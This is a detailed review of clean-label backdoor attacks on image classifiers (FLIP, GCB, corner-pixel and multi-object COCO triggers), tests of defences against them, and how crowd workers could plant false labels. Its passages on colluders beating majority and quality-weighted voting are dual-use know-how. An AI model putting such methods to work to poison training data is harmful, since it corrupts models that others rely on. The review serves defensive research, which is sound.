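When 3% of the training labels are false, the attack almost always works and lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. An attacker would have little reason to go that far, because the last 500 false labels raise success by 0.4 points and lower accuracy by 0.8.

This loss has a different cause from the loss in the natural-trigger attacks. Ordinary test pictures do not contain the wave, so the backdoor causes no errors on them. Accuracy falls because the network has learned false labels for ordinary pictures and applies them to similar pictures. The wave is also relatively easy to plant. With a trigger that alters only three pixels, 1,500 false labels gave 29.9% success and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, whereas small black-and-white patches in the four corners reached 95.3% success with 300.

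One baseline in the paper is close to the corner-pixel attack. It scores each picture by how well its pixels match the wave, which is a linear score over the whole picture with the trigger as its weights, and relabels the top scorers. This needed about ten times as many false labels as FLIP and did about as well as relabelling at random. The wave is so faint that the best-matching trucks presumably score high because of unrelated bright and dark areas, and adding the wave to another truck may change its score only slightly. Relabelling by a simple score can plant a feature that real pictures show in varying degrees, but apparently not an arbitrary pattern.

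Reports differ on how well FLIP works when the attacker guesses the wrong network. Jha and colleagues report 98% success when they prepared 1,500 labels for ResNet-32 and the owner trained a ResNet-18. Success was 40% when the owner only retrained the last layer of a large pretrained transformer. Xu and colleagues, using the official code, got 86.3% with a network similar to the attacker's and 3.4% with a transformer. One important difference is that Jha and colleagues mostly attacked a single class, trucks, while Xu and colleagues attacked all classes except the target, which Jha and colleagues also found harder. Xu and colleagues were also promoting their own method. Together, the results suggest that FLIP transfers to similar networks but is unreliable on others.

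Jha and colleagues also considered owners who get their labels from another model, a common way of training a small network to imitate a larger one. A conventional backdoor in the larger model did not transfer to the smaller one, which responded to the wave only 0.2% of the time. A backdoor did transfer when the attacker supplied FLIP's soft labels directly. Skipping the third step made the attack stronger because the attacker no longer had to round the labels.

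The table lists where each of the three attacks involves an image edit. All of them leave the owner's training pictures alone.

| Step | Corner pixels (Rong and colleagues) | GCB (Xu and colleagues) | FLIP (Jha and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which labels to falsify | No edit | Generator redraws the attacker's copies | Attacker adds the trigger to copies |
| Training the owner's model | No edit | No edit | No edit |
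| Setting off the backdoor | No edit needed if the picture has the feature, otherwise a slight change to the corner | Generator redraws the picture | Attacker adds the trigger |
| Success on unedited pictures | 61% to 90% | Not reported | Does not apply, because ordinary pictures lack the trigger |

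## Tests of defences

An owner who suspects a backdoor can examine the finished model, change how the model trains, or check the labels before training. Researchers designed most defences for attackers who stamp a pattern onto training pictures, but a clean-image attack leaves no such pattern. The defences that have worked best against clean-image attacks use something the false labels did not affect, such as a few thousand correctly labelled pictures or an image network trained on other data.

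### Inspecting or repairing the trained model

Chen and colleagues tested seven defences against their attack, which makes a model miss one object whenever a certain combination of objects appears. They ran the tests on COCO with ML-Decoder, mostly using the backdoor that makes the model miss a traffic light when a person and a car are also present.

Trigger synthesis searches for a small patch that pushes any picture towards one label, because a model with a stamp-triggered backdoor usually has one. Chen and colleagues did not test this method, arguing that it would fail because their attack has no patch to find.

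The STRIP defence overlays clean pictures on a suspicious one and checks how the model's answers change. A stamped trigger tends to survive the mixing and keep forcing the same answer. Chen and colleagues overlaid 50 clean pictures, one at a time, on a street scene that contained the trigger. If the mixing had destroyed the trigger, the model should have reported the missing traffic light again in most of its answers, but the traffic-light counts looked ordinary. The person and the car usually stayed visible, so the trigger was still there.

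A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most influence one output, and on a stamped picture it tends to highlight the stamp. On the street scene, the map for "traffic light" covered the traffic light. For a model trained to report a truck that is not there, the map for "truck" covered the car, so the error looks like an ordinary confusion between two vehicles.

Activation clustering takes all training pictures with a given label, records the last hidden layer's response to each, and splits them into two groups. A very small group suggests poisoned examples. For pictures labelled "truck", the groups held 56% and 44%, and the plots for televisions and dogs looked similar. The method cannot help against the disappearing attack, because the falsified pictures no longer carry the label the defender would inspect.

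The other three defences try to repair the model. In fine-tuning, the owner continues training on a small set of correctly labelled pictures. Chen and colleagues used 5,000 of them for five passes and kept most of the network frozen. Attack success fell from about 90% but was still 65%. They suspect it fell because a few of the clean pictures contained the trigger. At a trigger frequency of 1.5%, about 75 of the 5,000 would show a person, a car and a correctly labelled traffic light, which contradicts the backdoor. Clean pictures never contain the stamp that BadNets uses as its trigger, so they provide no such correction against it. The test doesn't show whether fine-tuning the whole network would have worked better.

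Pruning removes the neurons that respond least to clean pictures, on the theory that a backdoor uses neurons that ordinary inputs don't activate. Here it raised attack success, while mAP gradually fell. Chen and colleagues speculate that the removed neurons had been suppressing the backdoor because they had learned to report traffic lights in pictures with only part of the trigger combination. A simpler possibility is that pruning makes the model miss more objects of every kind. The attack succeeds when the model misses a traffic light, so pruning would raise this measure even if it did nothing to the backdoor.

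Input preprocessing alters each image before it reaches the model, to try to disrupt the trigger. Chen and colleagues applied six image transformations, after first fine-tuning the whole model on 10,000 transformed clean images so that it could handle them. With more passes of fine-tuning, attack success fell from 90% to 38%, but mAP also fell from 90% to 70%, which is probably too large a loss for an owner who only suspects a backdoor.

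Lee and colleagues designed their defence for this multi-label attack, based on a difference in how the weights of clean and backdoored networks converge during training. They reset part of the suspicious model's weights to fresh starting values and then fine-tune it. To preserve accuracy, they use a few iterations of knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to copy another network's outputs. Unlike the fine-tuning that Chen and colleagues tried, this defence doesn't require the owner to have extra clean images.

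### Defences tested on the generated trigger

Xu and colleagues tested nine more recent defences against GCB, their attack that finds a natural feature with a generative network and redraws pictures to show it. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, with FLIP for comparison. Without a defence, GCB succeeds on every picture.

| Defence | What it does | Clean accuracy after defence, GCB | Attack success left, GCB | Attack success left, FLIP |
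|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | Finds pictures whose training error falls unusually fast, then makes the model unlearn their labels | 69.3% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| D-BR | Looks for pictures to which the network is unusually sensitive | 84.2% | 100.0% | 22.1% |
| CLP | Prunes parts of the network that react too strongly to small input changes | 92.4% | 100.0% | 20.6% |
| EP | Prunes neurons with an unusual spread of activations | 90.6% | 100.0% | 80.9% |
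| NAB | Plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's | 88.8% | 100.0% | 70.2% |
| ASD | Splits the data into trusted and suspect parts and stops relying on the suspect labels | 90.9% | 100.0% | 62.2% |
| MSPC | Finds pictures whose predicted label survives when the pixel values are scaled | 91.5% | 23.9% | 17.2% |
| ReBack | Tries to reconstruct the trigger and then remove it | 88.7% | 71.6% | 39.7% |
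| PIPD | Isolates suspected pictures over repeated rounds | 91.8% | 87.7% | 66.9% |

Only MSPC had a large effect on GCB, but it left about a quarter of the attack working. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to GCB's asymmetric trigger, which is weaker in the training pictures than in the redrawn ones. Many defences rely on poisoned examples forming a separate group inside the network, but the relabelled pictures blend gradually into the clean ones. The same property explains the result for ABL, because the network learns the false labels on these pictures relatively slowly.

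It is unclear how many false labels these tests used. The paper's default poisoning rate is 1%. However, *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same team, reports four of the nine GCB results with identical accuracy and attack success, and gives the rate as 5%. The table's results might therefore come from an attack with five times as many false labels as the GCB paper's headline results.

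The older methods did no better. Neural Cleanse, a form of trigger synthesis, gave GCB models scores close to those of clean models and below its alarm threshold. STRIP produced similar distributions for clean and triggered images. Compressing, recolouring or geometrically distorting images before classification left GCB's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 at 98% or more, while clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to between 77.6% and 84.9%. Applying such changes during training also failed to stop the attack, which still succeeded at least 97.6% of the time. This resolves for GCB a concern that Rong and colleagues raised about their corner-pixel trigger, which nobody has tested in the same way.

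Owners who have some trustworthy data are in a much better position. Xu and colleagues also tested seven defences that use 2,500 clean, correctly labelled images, equal to 5% of the training set. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model in a way that makes it less sensitive to small changes in its weights. It cut GCB's success rate to 1.8% and left clean accuracy at 92.7%. SAU generates small distortions that fool both the suspect model and the model being repaired, then trains the second model to resist them. It left a success rate of 5.4%, with 90.6% clean accuracy. A third method left 21.1%, and the remaining four left between 78% and 100%. GCB therefore resisted most of these defences, as Xu and colleagues claim, but an owner needs only one that works.

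Fine-pruning combines pruning with fine-tuning on clean data, and the two papers seem to disagree about its effect. The GCB paper reports that attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed constant as pruning progressed. In the CLIP paper, attack success after fine-pruning with 5% clean data averaged 17.7% across FLIP and GCB, so the figure for GCB was at most 35.4%. The fine-tuning after pruning probably explains the difference because, as with the traffic lights, the clean pictures include some that show the natural trigger with its true label.

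### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Xu and colleagues tried five training methods. Four were developed to limit the harm from accidental labelling errors, which are common in datasets. Self-paced learning (SPL) starts with examples that are easy for the network and adds harder ones later. Bootstrapping mixes the recorded label with the network's own prediction. DivideMix separates examples with a low training error from those with a high one and treats the latter as unlabelled. MentorMix gives less weight to examples that look mislabelled and blends examples together. The fifth method, PRL, is meant to make networks robust to altered inputs.

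The table gives the attack success rate remaining after each defence. GCB used 1% false labels. The FLIP variant used 3% and a trigger optimised for strength.

| Training method | GCB, CIFAR-10 | FLIP variant, CIFAR-10 | GCB, CIFAR-100 | FLIP variant, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 78.2% | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| SPL | 100% | 9.4% | 78.2% | 48.8% |
| PRL | 100% | 82.8% | 87.6% | 47.9% |
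| Bootstrapping | 100% | 14.3% | 93.9% | 94.4% |
| DivideMix | 100% | 24.4% | 86.7% | 64.5% |
| MentorMix | 100% | 35.6% | 92.7% | 80.3% |

None of the methods reduced GCB's success on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, DivideMix raised clean accuracy from 70.2% to 73.4%, but the backdoor still worked 87% of the time.

These methods assume that errors are random, and the assumption does real work. Suppose that 2% of the pictures outside the frog class carry the false label "frog", scattered without any pattern. Nothing in a picture of a truck tells the network whether its label is one of the false ones, so its best prediction gives "frog" a probability of about 0.02 and "truck" about 0.98. The usual logarithmic penalty then comes to

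−log 0.02 ≈ 3.9 for a false label, and −log 0.98 ≈ 0.02 for a true one.

The loss on a false label is nearly 200 times the loss on a true one, so a program can pick it out easily. If the same number of false labels all fall on pictures with a cloudy sky, a network that has learned the rule gives "frog" a probability near 1 for every cloudy picture. The loss on the false labels then falls to nearly zero and no longer distinguishes them from the true ones. The methods discount examples that the network fits poorly, so they don't discount the false labels.

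FLIP's labels fit the assumption somewhat better. Because the trigger is absent from the training pictures, no visible feature explains the false labels as well, so some of them probably keep a high error for longer. That would explain why four of the five methods cut the FLIP variant's success on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the results are mixed, and bootstrapping made the attack much stronger.

A method called DBD first trains the network on the images alone, so false labels can't distort the features it learns at that stage. In the CLIP paper, Xu and colleagues report that DBD left attack success at 6.9% for GCB and 1.6% for FLIP on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, according to the GCB paper, it left GCB's attack success at 1.3%, but clean accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. DBD is also slow, taking about 27,000 seconds for the whole procedure on CIFAR-10, compared with roughly 1,000 for training an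 ordinary model.

### Checking the labels

An owner can also look for the false labels and delete them before training the final model. CleanLab, a widely used program for this, implements Confident Learning, which flags an example when a trained model gives its recorded label a low probability.

Xu and colleagues found that CleanLab works on random label errors but not on GCB. Models were at least as confident in many of the attacker's labels as in the correct ones, for the reason given above. Xu and colleagues compared only confidence scores and did not report how well the attack works after cleaning and retraining.

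Cross-validation, the usual precaution against a model that has memorised errors in its training labels, should fail when the false labels follow a consistent rule. The owner splits the data into, say, five parts and checks the labels in each part with a model trained on the other four. This works for random mistakes, because a model that never saw a particular mislabelled truck is unlikely to classify it as a frog. But if 900 cloudy pictures are falsely labelled as frogs, about 720 of them are in the other four parts, and the model learns from those to label the remaining 180 as frogs too.

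Dey and Islam are more hopeful about defending against FLIP. They argue that the information a check uses matters more than the choice of check. They used FLIP's standard attack on CIFAR-10, with 1,500 false labels (3% of the training set) and the faint wave trigger. They then ran the same checks on several versions of the data's features. A feature here is a list of numbers that a network computes from a picture. During training, the network learns to give similar lists to pictures it treats alike.

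Their simplest check finds the 20 most similar pictures to each picture and computes

disagreement = (number of those 20 with a different label) ÷ 20.

A truck labelled "deer" should have mostly trucks as neighbours and score close to 1. The researchers measure how well a check ranks the pictures by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen false label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

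For an attack that makes the model classify dogs as cats, the check scored 0.546 with features from the model trained on the poisoned labels, barely better than guessing. With the same pictures, labels and formula, it scored 0.967 using features from DINOv2, a public image network trained on a large collection of unlabelled pictures. In the poisoned model's features, training on the false labels had moved the mislabelled dogs in among the cats, so their neighbours' labels matched the false label. DINOv2 was trained without these labels, so its features kept the dogs among other dogs.

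Dey and Islam tested whether the poor result came from using a small network trained on CIFAR-10, which might have worse features than DINOv2. They trained the same network on the correct labels, and the check then scored 0.995. This is a convincing control, and it shows that fitting the false labels damaged the network's features. An owner couldn't use it as a defence, because somebody with correct labels has nothing to check.

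### What the audits delete, and what remains of the attack

Ranking the labels well is useful only if the final model is safer. Dey and Islam therefore deleted the most suspicious pictures, retrained the network from scratch and measured the attack again. Their best audit compares each picture with the average features of every class:

suspicion = (similarity to the closest class average) − (similarity to the average of its labelled class).

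False labels distort the class averages, so the audit computes each average, then recomputes it without the 20% of the class furthest from it. It then uses the neighbour check to count the pictures whose labels differ from those of most of their neighbours, and deletes that many pictures. An owner can apply this rule without knowing how many labels are false.

The comparison is with SPECTRE, which uses statistics designed to withstand outliers to find unusual examples among the poisoned model's features. Jha and colleagues recommended SPECTRE after testing three defences against FLIP. The table gives averages over three training runs.

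| Attack | Defence | Pictures deleted, of 50,000 | Clean accuracy | Attack success left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks classified as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| | Class-average audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs classified as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| | Class-average audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

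Both defences stop the attack on trucks. SPECTRE deletes a fifth of every class to do so, while the audit deletes 6% of the pictures and recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to the false labels. Only 1,500 labels are false, so at least about half of the pictures the audit deletes are correctly labelled. To compare the methods at equal protection, Dey and Islam calculated how many correctly labelled pictures each would delete while catching 90% of the false labels in the truck attack. SPECTRE would delete 8,555 and the audit 69. The calculation requires knowing which labels are false, which a dataset's owner would not know.

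Computing the DINOv2 features takes about 8% of the time needed to train the classifier once. SPECTRE needs a trained model before it can start, so using it and then retraining takes about twice as long as training once.

The audit is a partial defence on the harder class pairs. It left attack success rates of 24.3% for dogs classified as cats, 24.4% for cats as dogs and 24.6% for cars as trucks. Some of this is confusion between similar classes that a clean model also shows. Most of the remainder seems to come from pictures that look plausible under the false label. Dey and Islam counted 265 dog pictures that could carry the label "cat" while at least half of their neighbours were cats. For trucks labelled as deer, the count was zero. They computed this count for all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found 29 with a count of zero. They trained models for only one of those 29, so only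 one case supports the rule that a zero count means a complete defence.

AUROC was a poor guide to how much protection a check gives. In the dog attack, the neighbour check had the AUROC of 0.967 quoted above, but attack success was still 53.6% after retraining. Confident Learning, applied with cross-validation to the DINOv2 features, had an AUROC of 0.959 and left attack success at 67.3%. The class-average audit had the lowest AUROC, 0.951, but left attack success at about 25%. All three checks deleted the same number of pictures.

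The way AUROC is calculated explains much of this. A score of 0.967 means that an average false label ranks above 96.7% of the 48,500 true ones. The other 3.3% is about 1,600 pictures, more than the number of false labels, so correctly labelled pictures can fill the top of the list. AUROC also counts how a check orders the tens of thousands of pictures that nobody would delete, but only the top of the list matters when the owner deletes fewer than 3,000. Dey and Islam recommend judging an audit by the retrained model instead.

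The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Xu and colleagues show that a poisoned model's confidence does not help find GCB's false labels, and Dey and Islam find much the same for FLIP. When they scored each label by the poisoned model's own error, catching 90% of the false labels in the dog attack would have meant deleting 29,393 correctly labelled pictures. They also show that a similar check can work on features that the false labels never influenced. Confident Learning still did badly on those features, perhaps because it trains a new classifier on the labels it is checking.

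Any of these defences may do worse against an attacker who knows which one the owner will use and plans around it.

### Would an audit catch a natural trigger?

Dey and Islam tested their audit only on CIFAR-10, with one network design and FLIP's artificial wave trigger. DINOv2 also handles CIFAR-10 pictures unusually well, since a nearest-neighbour classifier built on its features gets 96.3% of them right. Its features for medical scans or satellite pictures might not group as neatly. Nobody appears to have published a test of the audit on a natural trigger.

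The neighbour check may do worse against natural triggers. FLIP scatters its false labels over pictures that need not resemble one another, whereas an attacker using a natural trigger relabels every picture that has the feature, so the relabelled pictures resemble one another by design. If DINOv2 places cloudy trucks close together, the 20 nearest neighbours of a cloudy truck are other cloudy trucks, all labelled "frog", and the disagreement score is zero. Dey and Islam describe a mild form of this problem, in which false labels in the same region begin to shield one another.

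The class-average audit should be less vulnerable. In the worked example with 900 false labels, the average for trucks still comes from 4,900 correctly labelled trucks, and a cloudy truck is presumably still closer to it than to the average frog. The attacker also has less freedom than with FLIP, because relabelling only the trucks that look a little like frogs would leave other cloudy trucks with correct labels that contradict the rule.

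The closest published test uses CLIP, the public network that matches pictures to descriptions. In the CLIP paper, Xu and colleagues present CGD, a defence against eleven attacks that include both FLIP and GCB. Given only the names of the classes, CLIP estimates the probability that each name fits a picture, and CGD computes

label error = −log (probability that CLIP gives to the recorded label).

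CGD marks the pictures with the highest label errors as suspects. It adds pictures that the owner's model fits unusually well after five training passes, which helps against clean-label attacks. It treats about 70% of the pictures as clean. The owner then fine-tunes the backdoored model to fit the clean pictures, unlearn the suspects' labels, and move closer to CLIP's predictions on the suspects.

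On CIFAR-10, CGD cut attack success from 100% to 0.0% for GCB and from 99.2% to 0.5% for FLIP. Clean accuracy rose to 92.3% and 92.5%, because CGD also reversed the accuracy loss that false labels ordinarily cause. With CGD, GCB's success was also 0.0% on CIFAR-100. These results are the strongest evidence that an outside model can be used to detect false labels attached to a natural feature. They come from the team that designed both GCB and CGD, which had no obvious motive to exaggerate how easily GCB fails but did have a new defence to promote.

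Averaged over FLIP and GCB, fine-tuning on the clean pictures alone left attack success at 97.2%. Adding the unlearning step reduced it to 37.2%, and adding CLIP's predictions as well brought it close to zero. Finding the suspicious labels is therefore not enough if the owner keeps the old model and only trains it a little further. Dey and Islam avoided this problem by starting again with a new network.

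It is less certain how good the outside model has to be. When the team added noise to CLIP's answers until it got only 11.6% of CIFAR-100 right, CGD still held the attacks they tested to 5% success or less. But on SVHN, a collection of house-number digits where CLIP recognises only 13.4% of the pictures even without added noise, CGD failed completely against one attack with an edited trigger. It caught others on SVHN because the stamped pictures were suspiciously easy for the owner's own model. Pictures relabelled by a clean-image attack tend not to be easy in this way, so the defence would depend almost entirely on CLIP. The team left clean-image attacks out of its tests on SVHN and the other additional collections because FLIP worked poorly on large collections and GCB took a lot of computation to run.

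All the GCB results also use redrawn test pictures, so the natural success rate against a defended model is unknown.

There seems to be no published label audit for triggers made of several objects. Chen and colleagues included none among their seven tests, and both CGD and the audits by Dey and Islam assume one label per picture. A dataset's owner could take a multi-label model trained on other data, run it on the dataset, and list every picture where it detects a traffic light that the labels omit. A clean ML-Decoder detected the light in about 90% of the COCO pictures with the trigger, so an outside model of similar quality would flag roughly 1,100 of the 1,200 pictures whose labels the attacker changed. The list would also include pictures where annotators missed a light or the outside model made a mistake, and the owner would still have to notice that many of the flagged pictures show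 a person and a car.

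## Who can change labels, and what labelling practice shows

To plant their backdoors, researchers overwrote entries in a file of finished labels. An attacker outside the laboratory has to get false labels into that file through whatever process the model's owner uses to collect them. The attack papers take four things for granted:

1. The attacker can see the training pictures.
2. The attacker can give a picture a label of their choosing.
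3. The attacker can tell which pictures contain the trigger.
4. The false labels reach training without anybody outvoting or correcting them.

The assumed attacker differs between papers. Chen and colleagues assume a malicious company that labels the whole dataset, and Rong and colleagues also consider a business that outsources its image labelling. Jha and colleagues describe colluding crowd workers and, separately, a model whose outputs serve as labels. Xu and colleagues extend the threat to individual annotators who see only part of the data.

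People who label pictures can see the ones they receive, but whether they can spot the trigger depends on what it is. A worker can tell at a glance that a street scene contains a person, a car and a traffic light. If a program chose the trigger, the worker has to copy the pictures to another computer, score them there, and note which ones to mislabel. A few thousand random pictures are enough to estimate the score cut-off, so the worker doesn't need the whole collection. Getting a chosen label accepted is harder, and the four kinds of attacker differ a great deal in how easily they can do it.

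### One crowd worker

Chen and colleagues planted their traffic-light backdoor in COCO, whose labelling process is well documented. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and split the job into stages. The last column of the table is an inference from the paper's rules.

| Stage | Workers | How the answers count | What one malicious worker could do |
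|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the categories in a picture | 8 per picture | A category is present if any worker marks it | Add a category, but not remove one |
| Marking every object of a category | 8 per picture | Marks from all the workers go forward | Add a mark, but not remove one |
| Outlining an object | 1 per object | The worker draws an outline or reports that the category is absent | Possibly remove a real object |
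| Checking the outline | 3, then 2 more if any of them rejects it | With five votes, the outline needs at least four approvals | Force a second look, but not reject an outline alone |

In the first stage, a single worker can add a category to an image but cannot keep one out. If one worker drags a truck icon onto a street scene with no truck, the image moves to the next stage marked as containing a truck, whatever the other seven do. If that worker ignores a traffic light, any of the other seven can still report it. Lin and colleagues chose this rule because they cared most about not missing objects and could remove false additions later.

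They calculate that if each worker has a 50% chance of marking an object, all eight will miss it in 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, of cases. If one of the eight is malicious and never marks it, this rises to 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Chen and colleagues removed the traffic light label from about 1,200 pictures. A single malicious worker who saw all 1,200 at this stage would cause about five extra omissions, even if each honest worker had only a 50% chance of marking each light.

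A falsely added category gets further, but probably not into the finished data. If a picture without trucks is labelled as having one, eight people look for trucks in it at the next stage, and whoever has to outline the truck can report that there is none. Chen and colleagues used 80 categories, the same number for which COCO released outlines, so their labels presumably depend on these later stages too.

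The weak point is outlining, where cost limited the team to one worker per object. Their description does not make clear whether one report of "no traffic light here" was enough to drop the category. If it was, a malicious worker could remove the traffic light label, but only from the pictures they were assigned.

Lin and colleagues also screened workers. Only about one in three passed the training task for outlining, and the team threw out work by people who were often wrong. This screening catches careless workers much more easily than those who mislabel selectively. COCO pictures contain 3.5 categories on average, so a worker who omits the traffic light label from 1.5% of pictures and is otherwise perfect misses only about 0.4% of all the categories they should mark.

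ImageNet uses a different process, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The team first searched the web for each category, such as "whippet". Workers then saw the resulting pictures with a definition of the category and confirmed or rejected each one. A picture entered the collection only with "a convincing majority of the votes". To work out how much agreement each category needed, the team had at least 10 people vote on a first sample of its pictures. Five votes might be necessary for Burmese cats and far fewer for cats in general.

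The search fixes the proposed label, and a worker in this process can only accept or reject it. To get a picture of a truck under a cloudy sky labelled "frog", the attacker needs a search for frogs to have returned that picture, and then enough votes to keep it.

Colluding workers could also reject pictures instead of mislabelling them. In the worked example with a feature in 2% of the pictures, they could vote down all 900 pictures that show the feature outside the target class. The feature would then appear only in the 100 pictures that belong to the target class. Every label in the collection would be true, so a label audit would find nothing. The effect would probably be weaker than that of false labels, because the network can fit those 100 pictures by recognising frogs, without using the clouds. None of the four attack papers tests this.

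### How many labels are wrong anyway

False labels are easier to hide in data that already contain many mistakes. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker's changes are hard to tell from ordinary errors, and cite a report that 30% of a Google emotions dataset is severely mislabelled. Image collections labelled by careful voting can be far cleaner. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 ImageNet test pictures by hand and found 5 errors (0.33%), though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.8%.

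At an error rate of 0.33%, a collection of 50,000 pictures would have about 167 wrong labels. The corner-pixel attack by Rong and colleagues falsifies about 2,250 labels, which would raise the error rate more than tenfold. The smallest attack by Xu and colleagues needs 45 false labels, fewer than the accidental errors.

The 0.33% figure covers only whether the labelled object is in the picture. Many pictures show several objects, and the recorded label may not be the best one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) used a set of image models to propose labels for the 50,000 validation pictures. At least one model disagreed with the original label on 24,889 of them, nearly half. This doesn't mean that the original labels were wrong. Five human annotators then reviewed each of these pictures, answering yes, no or maybe for up to eight candidate labels.

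It kept the original labels of the other 25,111 pictures without human review. This saves money and is reasonable when label errors are accidental. But if an attacker had falsified the training and validation labels by the same rule, models trained on those data would tend to agree with the false validation labels, and those pictures would skip human review.

### A group of colluding workers

Jha and colleagues write that worker quality varies so much that colluding workers could easily mislabel a dataset without anyone noticing. Their example of a dataset labelled by crowd workers is ImageNet, but its voting procedure makes the claim doubtful, mostly because of the arithmetic.

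Suppose three randomly assigned workers vote on each picture and the majority decides. Honest workers always vote correctly, and colluders cast a share q of all the votes. A false label wins if colluders cast at least two of the three votes on that picture, which happens with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³.

At q = 10%, this is 2.7% + 0.1% = 2.8%. The table shows the share of the wanted pictures on which the colluders win for different numbers of votes.

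| Votes per picture | Colluders cast 10% | Colluders cast 30% | Colluders cast 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16.3% | 68.3% |
| 10, with six needed | 0.01% | 4.7% | 63.3% |

If the colluders try to relabel every picture that has the trigger, these percentages are the shares they succeed in relabelling. In the worked example they try to change 900 labels. With 10% of the votes, they change 90 if each picture gets one vote, about 25 with three votes and about 8 with five. The other pictures with the trigger keep their true labels and contradict the rule the colluders want the model to learn.

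The idealised learner described earlier ignores a false rule until half of the trigger pictures are relabelled. Colluders must cast half of the votes to reach that share, whether each picture gets one, three or five votes. A group that casts 10% or 30% of the votes would therefore fail against this learner even without redundant labelling, because random assignment leaves most of the trigger pictures to honest workers. Redundancy matters for real networks because false labels can harm them at lower shares, as the subpopulation experiments by Jagielski's team showed.

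Casting 10% of the votes would also take a lot of work. Naming the categories in COCO took about 20,000 worker hours, so a tenth of that stage would take one person about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. One person with one account would still gain nothing under three-way voting, assuming nobody votes twice on the same picture, so the attacker needs accomplices or several accounts.

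Attackers who can choose their pictures need far fewer votes. To win all 900 labels with three votes each, they need two votes on each picture, or 1,800 of the project's 150,000 votes (1.2%). Workers could do this if the platform let them skip tasks until a cloudy picture came up, or if it handed out pictures in batches that kept similar ones together. If all the pictures from one roadside camera went to the same two accounts, and the trigger appeared only in that camera's pictures, the relabelled share would be 100%. Random assignment is an easy precaution, but it protects the owner only if workers can't get around it.

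Colluders who vote without knowing which pictures the others have also leave evidence in the voting record. If they hold 10% of the votes and each picture gets three votes, exactly one colluder votes on 24.3% of the pictures the group wants to mislabel. That colluder is outvoted, but the record still contains a lone vote for "frog" on a picture of a truck. The group leaves about nine such votes for each label it changes, all for the same wrong answer and all on cloudy pictures. Colluders can avoid this by checking with each other and lying only when two of them have the same picture, but that takes more organisation.

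Many projects give some workers' votes more weight than others'. The survey *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) reports that majority voting works very well when votes are weighted by each worker's estimated quality, and that these estimates can also help project managers drop bad workers. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes a related scheme in which a few workers label each picture, a statistical model combines their answers, and a learning algorithm is used while labels are still being collected.

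These methods are good at finding people who make many mistakes. Against a patient attacker, weighting could backfire. A common weight for a worker with accuracy p on yes-or-no questions is

log(p / (1 − p)).

An attacker who mislabels only the 1.8% of pictures that matter to the attack has an accuracy of 98.2% and a weight of 4.0. Two honest workers who are right 85% of the time have a weight of 1.7 each. When both disagree with the attacker, the attacker's label wins by 4.0 to 3.5. Estimating accuracy separately for each category would make this attack harder, because the attacker would stand out for wrongly answering "yes" to "frog" or for missing far more traffic lights than anyone else.

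Disagreement among honest annotators also helps attackers. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), several annotators picked out the objects in each picture, and each object got the label they chose most often. If three honest annotators choose three different breeds of terrier, two colluders who agree on a fourth can decide the label. If each picture gets five votes and the colluders cast 10% of all votes, the chance that a picture has at least two colluders is 8.1%. If the honest annotators all agreed, the attackers would need at least three colluders, and the chance of that is 0.9%. Fine-grained categories are therefore easier to attack than broad ones such as trucks and frogs, and a wrong breed would also look more like an honest mistake.

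### An attacker who sees a tenth of the data

One published result seems to contradict this. Xu and colleagues gave their attacker access to only 10% of the training images, and GCB still succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.15 points. With the same access, FLIP succeeded 20.4% and 1.3% of the time, respectively. Xu and colleagues conclude that the danger extends to individual annotators who see very little of a dataset.

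Xu and colleagues define the poisoned training set as the pictures that the attacker relabels plus all the remaining pictures with their true labels, and they describe no voting or review. So the attacker alone chose the labels for 10% of the pictures and could not change the other 90%. This corresponds to the first row of the table, one vote per picture, and the formula for majority votes does not apply.

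It is still surprising that the attack worked. The pictures the attacker could not see must include about nine correctly labelled pictures with the same feature for every one the attacker relabelled. Around 10% of the pictures with that feature were therefore relabelled, far too few for the idealised learner to adopt the rule.

The most likely explanation is that Xu and colleagues measured success on pictures redrawn by their generator, which show the trigger more strongly than the training pictures do. If the trigger is a blue tint, for example, the correctly labelled 90% are counterexamples to the rule for ordinary amounts of blue, but they include few or no pictures as blue as the redrawn ones. If the network has learned that more blue makes the target label more likely, it can classify ordinary bluish pictures correctly and still give the target label to redrawn ones.

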